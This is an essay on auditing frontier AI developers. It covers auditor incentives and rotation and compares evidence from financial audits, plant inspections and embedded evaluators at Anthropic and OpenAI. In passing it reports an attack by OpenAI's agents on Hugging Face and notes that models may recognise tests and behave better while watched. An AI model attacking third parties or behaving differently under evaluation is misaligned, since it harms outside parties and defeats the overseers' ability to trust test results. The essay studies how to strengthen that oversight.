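Suppose the government discovers only some of the missed violations. With the same $2 million payment and $1 million cost, good auditing is profitable only if the government discovers more than half of them. If it discovers one in ten, the payment would have to exceed $10 million. The government could keep the payment at $2 million and add a fine of more than $8 million for each miss it discovers, but a small non-profit might not survive such a fine, and few auditors would volunteer for the work.

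A government can detect some kinds of failure more easily than others. An attack on another company, such as the one OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face, has a victim who can report it. A gap in a developer's internal monitoring may harm nobody for years, and perhaps only the developer's staff know about it. To find such gaps, a government would need staff who repeat some of the audits, protected reports from employees, or a legal right to see internal incident logs.

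It must also decide what an auditor should have found. An auditor shouldn't lose its payment for missing a new kind of failure that no existing test could reveal. So the auditor needs an agreed list of required tests, along with records showing it ran them.

The scheme also makes auditors even more reluctant to admit that they missed an old flaw, and the developer usually wants it kept quiet too. Auditors would have less reason to stay silent if they could keep most of the payment when they promptly report their own mistakes.

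Bova and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out collusion and capture, and that a company's rewards for approval might exceed anything the government offers. In the journal version, they also find that incentives for auditors help less when there are about 10 AI companies than when there are 50, and there are even fewer than 10 frontier developers. The model therefore covers how to pay honest auditors for effort, but a separate safeguard has to deal with auditors' hopes of getting contracts or jobs from the developer.

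### Four arrangements compared

Under all four main arrangements proposed for AI, the auditor has something to lose by writing a harsh report, but the arrangements differ in what the auditor loses by missing a violation.

| Arrangement | Who picks the auditor | What a harsh report may cost the auditor | What a missed violation may cost the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays | Developer | The next contract, access, or jobs for its staff | Its reputation, if the miss becomes public |
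| Regulator assigns and a levy pays | Regulator or a random draw | Access or jobs, but no fees | Pay or future assignments, if someone checks |
| Licensed verifiers compete | Usually the developer, from a licensed list | The next contract, access, or jobs | Its licence, if the licensing body finds out |
| Insurers inspect | Insurer, though the developer picks the insurer | A policyholder | The cost of the claim, up to the policy limit |

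The first and third rows are similar because most plans for competing verifiers also let the developer choose and pay the verifier, but require the verifier to have a licence.

### The case against letting developers choose

Supporters call the licensed bodies independent verification organisations, or IVOs. The idea draws on "regulatory markets", a proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield in which governments set safety targets and companies must buy oversight from licensed private regulators. Fathom, a non-profit, promotes a version in which a government authorises and supervises the verifiers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, and California's SB 813 uses the same basic idea.

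An essay in AI Frontiers, which the Institute for Law & AI republished, objects that a verifier under these plans gets its income from the companies it certifies. A developer choosing between two licensed verifiers may prefer the one that requires less, even though competition is supposed to produce better safety standards. Licensing can exclude plainly incompetent firms, but it doesn't stop the rest from competing on leniency.

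Evidence from Gujarat supports this objection. The regulator there certified audit teams and could disqualify dishonest ones, yet plants could still buy a favourable report for less than the cost of proper measurements. The comparison is imperfect because few of a plant's customers would read its audit, while journalists, rival companies and large buyers would read a frontier developer's.

Public companies can't decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit, a point used in Fortune to argue for the FRONTIER Act, but they do hire and pay the auditor. After the Enron scandal, the United States created a body that registers, investigates and fines these auditors, while the companies kept paying them. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly, and they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. The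 financial example therefore supports supervising auditors, but it doesn't show that developers should choose them.

### Replies from supporters of competing verifiers

Supporters mainly reply that the alternative is worse. Legislators and agencies know less about frontier models than developers do, and fixed rules go out of date quickly. Private verifiers that compete for work have a reason to develop new tests. A government agency that assigns auditors would need the expertise to judge their competence, and it might keep using familiar firms long after their methods became obsolete.

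Bova and colleagues provide some support for this view. When they replaced the private auditors in their model with a government regulator that was always high-quality, unsafe behaviour fell further, but the regulator also slowed companies down where the risks were too low to justify it. Private auditors under vigilant incentives tended to stop investing in those cases. But Bova and colleagues find that excessive regulation is no longer an important concern if unsafe AI imposes large costs on people outside the companies, which is the usual argument for auditing frontier developers.

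Bova and colleagues also suggest that a developer would find it harder to collude with many verifiers than with one regulator. This is plausible if a regulator allocates the audits, but a developer that chooses its own verifier has to influence only the one it hires.

A verifier might also profit from being strict, because a certificate that is hard to earn is worth more to customers. Duflo and colleagues mention evidence from a separate study that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge somewhat higher prices even in Gujarat. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, founded the non-profit AVERI to promote independent audits of AI. He expects that large businesses buying AI models, along with insurers and investors, might demand such audits (Fortune, 2026). But a bank buying a chatbot mainly wants to know that it will work and won't expose the bank to lawsuits. The bank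 has less reason to pay to find out whether the developer's internal models could help someone make a biological weapon.

Fathom has moved part of the way towards the critics. Its general description of the scheme makes certification voluntary, but its essay *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The essay leaves open whether there should be one verifier or several, and concedes that a competitive market suits voluntary certification better than compulsory checks. That distinction is sensible, because companies that volunteer want a certificate customers will respect, while those required to have one may simply want to pass.

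Supporters also disagree with many auditors about what to check. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article by a Fathom author, compares verification to crash-testing a product and distinguishes it from auditing whether a developer kept its word. Product tests are easier to standardise and repeat, which would make back-checks easier too. But a verifier that tests only products could miss a dangerous model running inside the company, the abstraction error that Brundage and colleagues warn about.

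### Insurers as inspectors

The alternative in AI Frontiers is to require developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer collects premiums every year but has to pay for the damage if it overlooks a dangerous practice, so its own money is at stake when it judges a developer's safety. This resembles a vigilant incentive. Victims and courts expose the insurer's mistakes, so the government has less monitoring to do.

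But the insurer covers losses only up to the policy limit. Suppose an accident would cost $20 billion, the policy covers $500 million, and a thorough audit would lower the yearly chance of the accident from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The audit is worth $100 million a year to society but only $2.5 million to the insurer, which would pay for a $1 million audit but not for a $5 million one. Its incentive is weakest for the worst disasters, which may exceed any policy limit and leave nobody able to collect.

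Insurers would also need to know what happens inside the companies they cover. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the American think tank CSIS, insurers currently can't see which models their clients use, how the clients control them, or whether the claimed safeguards exist. CSIS adds that the cyberinsurance market took about 20 years to mature and never built a way to verify clients' security. Cyberinsurers learned to price risk but did little to reduce it.

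The risk from frontier AI would be harder to price, since serious accidents are rare and the record of last year's models is weak evidence about next year's. An insurer could collect premiums for several profitable years before finding out that it had misjudged a developer. It would also lose money only on harms that victims could prove the developer was liable for.

Insurers therefore need auditors and can't replace them. An insurer that hires the auditor would at least want an accurate report, because a lenient one could lead it to charge too little. But developers could still shop for an undemanding insurer, so a compulsory scheme would need minimum cover and minimum inspection standards.

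### Assigning auditors when few are qualified

The shortage of auditors seems to favour competing verifiers. Bova and colleagues (2024) note that testing cutting-edge systems takes the kind of talent and experience found at companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. A profitable market for audits could persuade some of these companies' staff to leave and start audit firms, though a developer might later buy a successful one. A government scheme with low fixed fees would struggle to attract such people.

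But assigned auditors can be paid well. In Gujarat, the central fund paid nearly twice the usual price, and more auditors applied than the researchers could use. AI audits would cost far more, but the sums are small for frontier developers. If five developers each needed two audits a year at $1 million apiece, a levy would have to raise $10 million a year.

A shortage of auditors is also a weaker objection to assignment than it seems, because the same few people would have to do the audits whoever chose them. Even with only three qualified firms, assignment prevents a firm from winning more clients by being lenient. If developers choose, three firms are enough for a developer to push for leniency by threatening to switch, though a firm whose skills nobody else has can be stricter.

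Back-checks are harder to staff, because each one takes experts away from a first audit. Gujarat had them done by engineering colleges that never audited the sampled plants. The British and American government institutes could do the same for AI, repeating part of perhaps one audit in five, provided they didn't also do the original audits. They would need a legal right of access so that developers couldn't limit the rechecks.

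For compulsory audits of catastrophic risks, the evidence favours assigning the auditor, paying it a fixed fee from a levy and rewarding accuracy through back-checks. Audit firms could still compete for places on an approved panel, which a regulator would fill based on their methods and past accuracy. A developer could object to an assigned firm because of a conflict of interest, but it couldn't choose the replacement. This arrangement would give firms a reason to please the regulator, which may have political reasons to avoid a harsh finding. Drawing the auditor at random from the panel, as the researchers did in Gujarat, would stop the regulator from steering a sensitive audit towards a firm it expected to be lenient.

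## Does rotating auditors protect their integrity?

Rotation makes bribery less common in laboratory experiments, but studies of real audits support rotation less strongly. Replacing the person who leads an audit seems to do little harm. Replacing the whole firm raises costs and may lower audit quality for up to three years.

Random assignment, which the researchers used in Gujarat, determines which auditor gets a client but not how long the auditor keeps it. A limit on tenure wasn't enough to prevent false reports there, since they were common under the old rules despite a three-year maximum.

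### Why a corrupt deal needs a future

Nobody can enforce a corrupt deal in court. If Marlow, the invented developer from earlier, rewards its auditor and the auditor reports the violation anyway, Marlow can only stop the rewards. That threat works only if the auditor expects further rewards.

A simple repeated game illustrates this. In each engagement, Marlow gives the auditor a benefit worth B, and the auditor then decides whether to report a violation. Reporting earns the auditor G immediately, perhaps as an accuracy bonus, but ends the benefits from Marlow for good. After each engagement, there is a chance q that the two meet again; otherwise, they never do. The auditor values a benefit received one engagement later at a fraction d of what it would be worth now.

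An auditor who stays silent can expect future benefits worth qdB + (qd)²B + (qd)³B + …, which add up to qd/(1 − qd) × B. The deal holds when this sum is at least G.

If B is 1 and G is 2, qd must be at least two thirds for the deal to hold. With d at 0.95, that means q, the chance of meeting again, must be about 70 per cent or more. An auditor who is 98 per cent sure of returning expects future benefits worth 13.5 and stays silent. At 50 per cent, those benefits are worth 0.9, so the auditor reports. A regulator could also break the deal by raising G, but G would have to exceed 13.5 to make the first auditor report.

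The game covers corruption but not capture. Rotation might still help against capture, because a newcomer hasn't come to see the client's weaknesses as normal and has no past approval to defend.

### What if the same auditor comes back?

The formula assumes that an auditor who leaves never returns. Suppose instead that a regulator draws an auditor at random from a pool of N for every engagement, and that Marlow remembers how each auditor behaved. Each auditor then has a 1/N chance of getting each future engagement, so the future benefits are worth d/(1 − d) × B/N.

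With the same numbers, silence is worth 19/N in a pool of N auditors. In a pool of three, it is worth 6.3, which is easily enough to sustain the deal. Reporting is worth more than silence only if the pool has at least ten auditors. Frontier AI may not have ten qualified audit firms, so rotating the few that exist could leave corrupt deals intact.

### Fixed or random dates?

If everyone knows that an auditor will leave after five engagements, the auditor has no future benefits to lose in the fifth and will report. Marlow can foresee this and won't pay, which leaves the auditor with nothing to lose in the fourth engagement either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier engagement, so the deal never starts.

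A random rotation date works less well in this game. If the auditor has a one-in-five chance of leaving after each engagement, the average stay is also five engagements, but q is 0.8, future benefits are worth about 3.2, and the deal holds.

Real people may not reason backwards so thoroughly. An auditor might assume that Marlow will keep paying until the end. With three engagements to come, the future benefits are worth 2.7 and the auditor stays silent, but with two to come they are worth 1.9 and the auditor reports. Over a fixed five-engagement term, the auditor would therefore stay silent in the first two engagements and report honestly in the last three.

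Fixed rotation dates also let the developer plan around them. Marlow could schedule a risky release for a new auditor's first weeks, when the auditor knows least, or start courting the successor early. A regulator could make this harder by setting a fixed maximum term and replacing some auditors at random before they reach it. In the example, adding a one-in-five chance of being replaced after each engagement reduces the number of silent engagements from two to one.

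### The bribery experiments

In *Staff Rotation*, Abbink (1999) tested rotation at the University of Bonn with mostly student participants. In each of 30 rounds, a participant playing a firm could offer 1 to 9 talers, the experiment's currency, to a participant playing an official. Making an offer cost the firm 2 talers, and the official received three times any amount she accepted. She then chose between two options. One gave each of them 36 talers. The other gave the firm 56 and the official 30, and took 3 from each of the other 16 people in the session.

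If the official accepted a bribe, both players faced a 0.3 per cent risk of losing everything they had earned. The instructions never mentioned bribery. An official who cared only about money would keep the bribe and still choose the honest option, because it paid her 6 talers more. Firms therefore had a reason to offer a bribe only if they trusted her to return the favour.

Some pairs stayed together for all 30 rounds, while other participants got a new random partner every round. Offers averaged 2.93 talers in the fixed pairs and 1.65 with changing partners. Officials chose the harmful option in 43.3 per cent of rounds in the fixed pairs and 14.3 per cent with changing partners.

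Rotation affected both firms and officials. Firms in fixed pairs offered an average of 3.43 talers more after a favour than after an honest decision, but only 1.20 more when partners changed. Officials with changing partners were also less likely to do the favour after accepting a bribe, though the evidence for this is weaker when Abbink compares bribes of similar size.

The fixed pairs knew there would be 30 rounds, so by the backward reasoning described above they should never have started paying bribes. They paid them anyway, which is a reason to doubt that a known end date would stop corrupt deals from forming.

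Abbink's rotation also worked under conditions that AI auditing lacks. He divided the participants into groups of three firms and three officials, so a firm met the same official about once every three rounds. The participants did not know they were in such small groups and could not recognise a previous partner, but an AI developer would know which auditor had returned.

Later experiments agree that rotation makes officials less likely to return favours or accept bribes, but disagree on whether it deters firms from offering them. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that officials in both countries returned favours less often when their partners changed. Bühren reports that German firms anticipated this and offered fewer and smaller bribes. *Committed to reciprocate on a bribe or blow the whistle* (Špalek, 2020) tested rotation with officials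 who had committed themselves to returning favours. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions.

These experiments are good evidence that ongoing relationships support bribery. They leave out the main drawback of rotation, the loss of experience, because their new officials can choose the honest option as easily as experienced ones. Abbink says his data don't cover training, lost familiarity or higher salaries.

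### Replacing the person in charge

Financial audit has the longest record of rotation in practice. Since the reforms after the Enron scandal, American law has required the partner who leads a public company's audit and the partner who reviews it to step down after five years and stay off that audit for another five. The audit firm can stay indefinitely.

*On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) studied this rule with confidential data from the American audit regulator. The data covered 3,333 clients of six large audit firms from 2008 to 2014 and included 3,852 changes of lead partner, about 62 per cent of which came at the five-year limit.

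Gipper and colleagues' measures of audit quality included later corrections to a company's accounts, the regulator's findings about the audit, and unusual accruals. Accruals are the part of reported profit that doesn't match cash received or paid, which makes them easier to manipulate. On average, quality did not decline over a partner's five years. The researchers could have detected a yearly change in accruals as small as 0.07 per cent of a company's assets.

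New partners didn't bring much visible improvement either. Companies announced more corrections to past accounts in the two years after a change of partner, which is consistent with newcomers finding old errors, but the other measures showed no benefit. Some earlier studies of compulsory partner rotation had found better audit quality, some worse, and some no change.

Everyone in the sample worked under the five-year rule, so we can't conclude that partners can safely stay indefinitely. Gipper and colleagues suggest that five years may be short enough to prevent a serious decline, or that American regulators, investors and courts keep partners careful. AI auditors don't yet face comparable supervision, so they might become lenient sooner.

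Partners who left early, without an explanation such as retirement or promotion, were more likely to have led audits of accounts that later needed correction. Audit firms seem to remove some partners after poor work. Where no rule sets how long partners serve, this complicates comparisons of long and short tenures, because the partners who stay longest may be the ones who did well.

### Replacing the whole firm

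Changing the lead partner leaves the audit firm with its main financial incentive, which is to keep the client. Under mandatory firm rotation, a firm in its final term has no prospect of renewal.

Italy has required audit firm rotation since 1975. *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?* (Cameran, Marra and Pettinicchio, 2015) found that incoming firms worked 17 per cent more hours than normal in the first year and charged 16 per cent less. They later raised their fees by more than enough to recover the discount. Outgoing firms charged 7 per cent more than normal in their last year but didn't reduce their effort.

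Cameran and colleagues also found that the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a change of audit firm than later in the new firm's tenure. They concluded that the Italian evidence doesn't support compulsory rotation.

But another Italian study suggests that mandatory rotation has a benefit. Audit firms in Italy could serve three terms of three years each. Cameran and Prencipe (2016) found in *Mandatory audit firm rotation and audit quality* that auditors became more conservative in the last term, meaning less willing to let a client report doubtful profits. Zanella explains in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation* that a firm wants to be reappointed during its first two terms, but can't be after its third.

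Audit quality could be highest in the last term because the audit firm has learned more about the client or because it can no longer be reappointed. The firm has probably done most of its learning by the end of its second term, so the end of reappointment better explains a further improvement in the third. If that is right, regulators should prefer a single non-renewable term to several short renewable ones, because the auditor would never need to please the client to win reappointment.

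South Korea required companies to change audit firms periodically from 2006 to 2010. Gipper and colleagues cite Kwon, Lim and Simnett's *The Effect of Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation on Audit Quality* as evidence that new firms there had start-up costs and charged low opening fees. Choi, Lim and Mali (2017) found in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Big4 Effect on Audit Quality* that longer tenure generally improved audit quality, and concluded that the rule had not had its desired effect. Switching to one of the four largest audit firms also tended to improve quality, so the effect of rotation depends partly on which firm takes over.

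The European Union now requires both partners and firms to rotate, while the United States requires only partners to rotate. Pettinicchio (2020) points out in *Empirical evidence* that using both rules may bring in a fresh perspective more often but also gives auditors less reason to invest in learning about a client. *The audit mandatory rotation rule* (Cameran, Negri and Pettinicchio, 2015), a review of several countries' experience, concluded that research had not proved that the benefits of firm rotation outweigh its costs. An institute of EY, a large audit firm with a commercial interest in the question, published the review.

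The lack of a proven net benefit doesn't mean that rotation does more harm than good. Higher fees and extra hours show up in the data immediately, but the main benefit may be preventing scandals. Serious audit failures are too rare for most of these studies to show whether rotation prevents them.

The table shows what each kind of rotation can change. The American figures for changes of audit firm come from 431 cases in which companies switched when no rotation rule required it, so the figures may partly reflect trouble at those companies.

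| Who leaves | What this weakens | What remains | Evidence on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead auditor | Personal ties; reluctance to admit an old mistake | The firm's wish to keep the client; its usual methods | In the US, more hours and lower fees in the first year, with no average fall in quality |
| Lead and reviewing auditors together | The same, plus assumptions the two share | The firm's wish to keep the client | In the US, similar effects to a change of firm but much smaller |
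| Whole firm | The same, plus hopes of renewal in the final term | Staff members' hopes of a job with the client; need for access | In Italy, 17% more hours in the first year and lower earnings quality for three years |

Compulsory firm rotation can even make leniency more profitable if developers choose their auditors. Each firm regularly loses clients and has to win new ones, and a reputation for mild reports may help it do so. A regulator can remove this problem by assigning each firm its next client.

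### When an inspector returns to the same plant

Government inspectors don't depend on fees from the factories they inspect, so they offer a better test of how familiarity affects inspections. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) studied American inspections of medical device plants. The risk of a later product recall was 21 per cent higher after an investigator's second visit to a plant, and 57 per cent higher after the third, than after the first.

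INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017) describes data on 4,767 inspections, 2,863 recalls and 2,244 plants over seven years. A good inspection result usually predicted fewer recalls, but that result became less reliable when the same investigator returned to a plant.

The figure for third visits needs some caution because the appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* lists only 171 of them, compared with 1,285 second visits. The appendix also shows that the extra risk came from investigators who inspected a plant twice in a row. When someone else had inspected the plant in between, risk didn't rise and may have fallen. An investigator might therefore be able to return safely after a colleague has inspected the plant.

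Repeat investigators were no less likely to reach the most serious finding, which calls for official action, so the study doesn't show them covering up serious violations. They may have missed other problems, or plant staff may have relaxed because they knew what the investigator would look at. The agency didn't assign investigators at random and may have sent some of them back to plants with harder problems, though the association remained when Ball and colleagues adjusted for plants' recall histories and for differences between investigators.

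They estimated that rotating investigators would prevent about 100 recalls a year, a fifth of the total, for $800,000 in extra travel costs. The estimate assumes that repeat visits by the same investigator cause the additional recalls. If rotation prevented only a tenth as many recalls, the agency would pay about $80,000 for each one avoided, which could still be worthwhile for devices such as pacemakers.

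### When a lenient inspector takes the next turn

Rotation can also replace a strict inspector with a lenient one. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) studied American banks that federal and state supervisors examined in turn, usually every 12 or 18 months. The law set the order, so the banks couldn't choose their supervisor. Both supervisors rated banks from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on the same criteria.

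Federal and state supervisors both oversaw banks every time until they began taking turns. Agarwal and colleagues found that supervision was more lenient after the change. Between 1996 and 2010, federal supervisors made 62 per cent of the downgrades in the sample. State supervisors made 55 per cent of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal decisions. States with more lenient supervisors also had more bank failures.

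They found no support for the idea that corruption, including the hope of a later job at a bank, was the cause. State supervisors were more lenient when local unemployment was high, and some lacked money and skilled staff. Replacing individual state examiners would not have fixed either problem. An AI auditor that answers to a government eager to attract developers might have a similar bias, no matter who leads its team.

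Agarwal and colleagues also found some evidence that banks adjusted their accounts shortly before an examination by the stricter federal regulator. This supports keeping the exact date of an auditor's arrival secret, particularly if the developer knows which auditors are strict.

State regulators disputed some of the data. American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* reported their concern that two of the four researchers worked in the Federal Reserve system, which supplied some of the federal examiners. The concern is fair, but the fixed order of examinations makes it hard to attribute the gap to federal supervisors happening to get worse banks.

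The study also shows how rotation can expose leniency. If successors repeatedly find that problems an auditor rated as minor were already serious, a regulator has a reason to look at that auditor's files. The pattern has to appear over several handovers, because one disagreement may only mean that the new auditor had better tests.

### What rotation costs

A new auditor will miss things until it learns where the developer keeps its logs, which teams can change safeguards, and which explanations have proved wrong before. In the earlier invented example, the share of violations that reached the report rose from 38 to 42 per cent over an auditor's first four years, so replacing the auditor at that point would make the next report slightly less complete.

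Overlapping terms can reduce this loss. American audit firms seem to have incoming partners "shadow" the outgoing ones at large clients. Gipper and colleagues found that partners spent more total hours on these audits in the outgoing partner's last year, and that the new lead partner then did not need significantly more hours. At smaller clients, new partners did spend more time in their first year.

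If an overlap let a new AI auditor find 55 per cent of violations instead of the example's 40, and it still reported 95 per cent of those it found, it would report 52 per cent of all violations. That is more than either the unprepared newcomer or the auditor with four years in the role would report. The figures are invented, but they show why a good handover could matter more than the exact length of a term.

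A handover can also pass on the predecessor's mistakes. If Tarn's testers have come to see a monitoring gap as normal, they may teach their successors to do the same. The new team could test a sample of systems before reading Tarn's conclusions, then compare results. The handover file should still contain the raw evidence, failed tests and unresolved disputes. An auditor who knows a successor will read the file has less reason to leave out a violation.

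Secrecy makes handovers harder in AI than in accounting. Every rotation adds people who know about unreleased models and weaknesses in a developer's security, which raises the risk of leaks. A longer overlap between outgoing and incoming auditors means that more people hold this information at once. A developer could also use the risk as a pretext for giving new auditors less access.

Firm rotation also reduces the number of bidders. If a firm serves three years and must then stay away for five, a developer needs at least three qualified firms to avoid a gap. Firms that have sold the developer consulting work may have to stay out too. If only one eligible firm remains, it can charge what it likes, and the regulator can't easily dismiss it for poor work.

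### How long should an AI auditor stay?

Nobody has tested term lengths for AI auditors, so any proposed length is a guess. Evidence from other fields can still rule out some poor choices.

Years may be the wrong unit for limiting an AI auditor's term. A financial auditor who serves five years usually completes five annual audits. If a developer releases a major model every four months, its auditor could complete five audits in 20 months and fifteen in five years, and each one gives the two sides another chance to exchange favours. But friendships may depend more on time spent together than on the number of audits, so counting audits isn't a complete measure either.

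Auditors' knowledge also goes out of date at different speeds. A test designed to break one model's safeguards may be useless on the next, so replacing the tester loses little knowledge. Knowledge of a company's computing systems and decision-making probably lasts longer. This suggests shorter terms for people who test individual models and longer terms for people who examine security, internal use of models and management.

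A term of two or three years seems a reasonable starting point for the person leading an audit. Five-year terms did no detectable harm in American accounting, but AI auditors deal with their clients more often and under weaker supervision. Team members could leave at different times so that some of them always know the systems. Auditors would also need a cooling-off period before joining the developer, or it could hire each of them as soon as their term ended.

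A term of less than three years looks too short for the firm. If the Italian pattern carried over, the developer's auditor would always be in its weakest period. A single term of about five years would give the firm time to learn and would remove its incentive to seek renewal. This would be practical only if enough firms existed to take over. Until then, regulators could rotate individual auditors and have a second firm or a government institute recheck some of the work. Inspectors stationed permanently inside a developer might need shorter terms, since they see the same staff every day.

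A regulator could test some of these guesses by randomly assigning individual auditors terms of different lengths and having outsiders recheck a sample of their work. The same kind of trial for whole firms would take decades to give a clear answer because there are so few developers.

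## Can an inspector who works inside a developer stay independent?

An inspector can work inside a company for years and stay reasonably independent, but only with strong outside support. American nuclear inspectors have a public employer, a regional office that reviews their work, and a federal rule that requires the plant to let them in. The evaluators who began working inside AI developers in late 2026 also have outside employers, but they are there because the developers agreed.

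### What the developers promised

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei called this the key step in verifying any promise to slow development, and compared it to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for its competitors.

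Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same kind of access. Both companies also promised evaluators editorial freedom. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. At the end of the month, leading developers signed a White House accord that included independent evaluation but didn't explain how it should work.

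The companies' negotiating position was tougher. People familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its discussions, and that it reserved the right to approve reports only when it hadn't worked with the evaluator before. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

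Both companies worried that evaluators might carry secrets to a competitor. One idea under discussion was to have employees watch the embedded teams at work, which would make it harder for anyone to talk to an evaluator in confidence. Another was to stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, which would protect secrets but make each evaluator depend more on a single developer.

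### What they had agreed by the end of November

Anthropic was first, announcing on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. A month later, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table gives the main terms of four arrangements.

| Evaluator and developer | The work | Limits on access | Limits on publication |
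|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with office space and company hardware | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | Only a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve publication |
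| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months | OpenAI picks the employees they may speak to and can withhold information for security, technical or commercial reasons | OpenAI can request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | An on-site team for six weeks from early December | A handful of models and selected internal tests; OpenAI decides on further requests | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |

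METR also plans two assessments at OpenAI. The first will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The second will test OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI acknowledged that the first assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

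Goodfire's work is closer to consulting. It studies the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire said no. An auditor that might sell itself to its client would have far more at stake than a contract renewal.

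The financial terms vary too. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and desks. Anthropic has discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own funds, but it directly pays Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and an open letter from evaluators argued against embedding anyone who has other significant business with the developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent and rules out those who own shares in the company. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic for survival, but Faculty's staff would still have a reason not to upset their parent company's business partner.

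OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's promise. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance. Mowshowitz thinks the pilots are worth having but don't meet the commitment, which seems right.

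### What an inspector can see from inside

Tests of a finished model come too late to catch some of the worst problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. And an outsider with an API account can't examine how the company uses and monitors the model internally.

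Working inside a developer also saves an inspector time. With continuing access to OpenAI's records, the investigators of the Hugging Face attack might have noticed the gap in their transcripts on the first day and filled it on the second, without waiting to be invited back.

Another advantage is that the company can't prepare for an inspector who is always there. In an invented example, staff at the developer Marlow switch off a monitoring tool on 12 of 250 working days a year because it slows them down. A three-week visit on random dates has about a 53 per cent chance of including at least one of those days. If Marlow knows the dates, it can leave the tool on during the visit, and the chance falls to zero. An inspector who is there all year and notices only one lapse in five has a 93 per cent chance of catching at least one.

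That advantage shrinks if the inspector gets used to Marlow's habits. Once the inspector notices only one lapse in twenty, the chance falls to 46 per cent, and the surprise visitor does better.

Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. An embedded evaluator can read the unpublished material and publish reasoned conclusions about it. Readers then have to trust the evaluator instead of the company, which is an improvement only if the evaluator is independent.

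Gyges doubts that METR is independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside, that METR has too few people for the job, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority. The last objection is the most serious because METR could keep staff with conflicts off the team or hire more people, but it can't prevent Anthropic from removing it.

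### Inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has kept inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. Most sites have at least two "resident inspectors", who work there every day and live nearby. The NRC employs and pays them, and its regional offices supervise them.

Federal regulations give resident inspectors at nuclear plants nearly what Amodei proposed. The operator must provide a rent-free office and "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular employees. Plant staff may not tell one another that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. An AI developer can promise the same access, but a nuclear operator would break the law by withdrawing it.

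The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long limited resident inspectors to seven years at one site, up from an earlier limit of five. The limit is meant to protect inspectors' objectivity, but longer stays preserve knowledge of the plant and spare families a move. Inspectors meet plant staff at school and in shops as well as at work, so banning all social contact would be unrealistic. Under federal ethics rules, officials should instead stay out of matters in which a reasonable person would question their impartiality, and they generally may not accept gifts worth more than $20 an occasion or $50 a year from a regulated company. NRC inspectors and their spouses may not own shares in the companies that run the plants.

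A resident's opinion isn't final either. Regional managers visit the sites, specialists from the regional office do their own inspections, and a panel decides how serious the more important findings are. These checks help most with problems a resident has noticed but underrated, and the visiting specialists are the main protection against problems the resident no longer sees.

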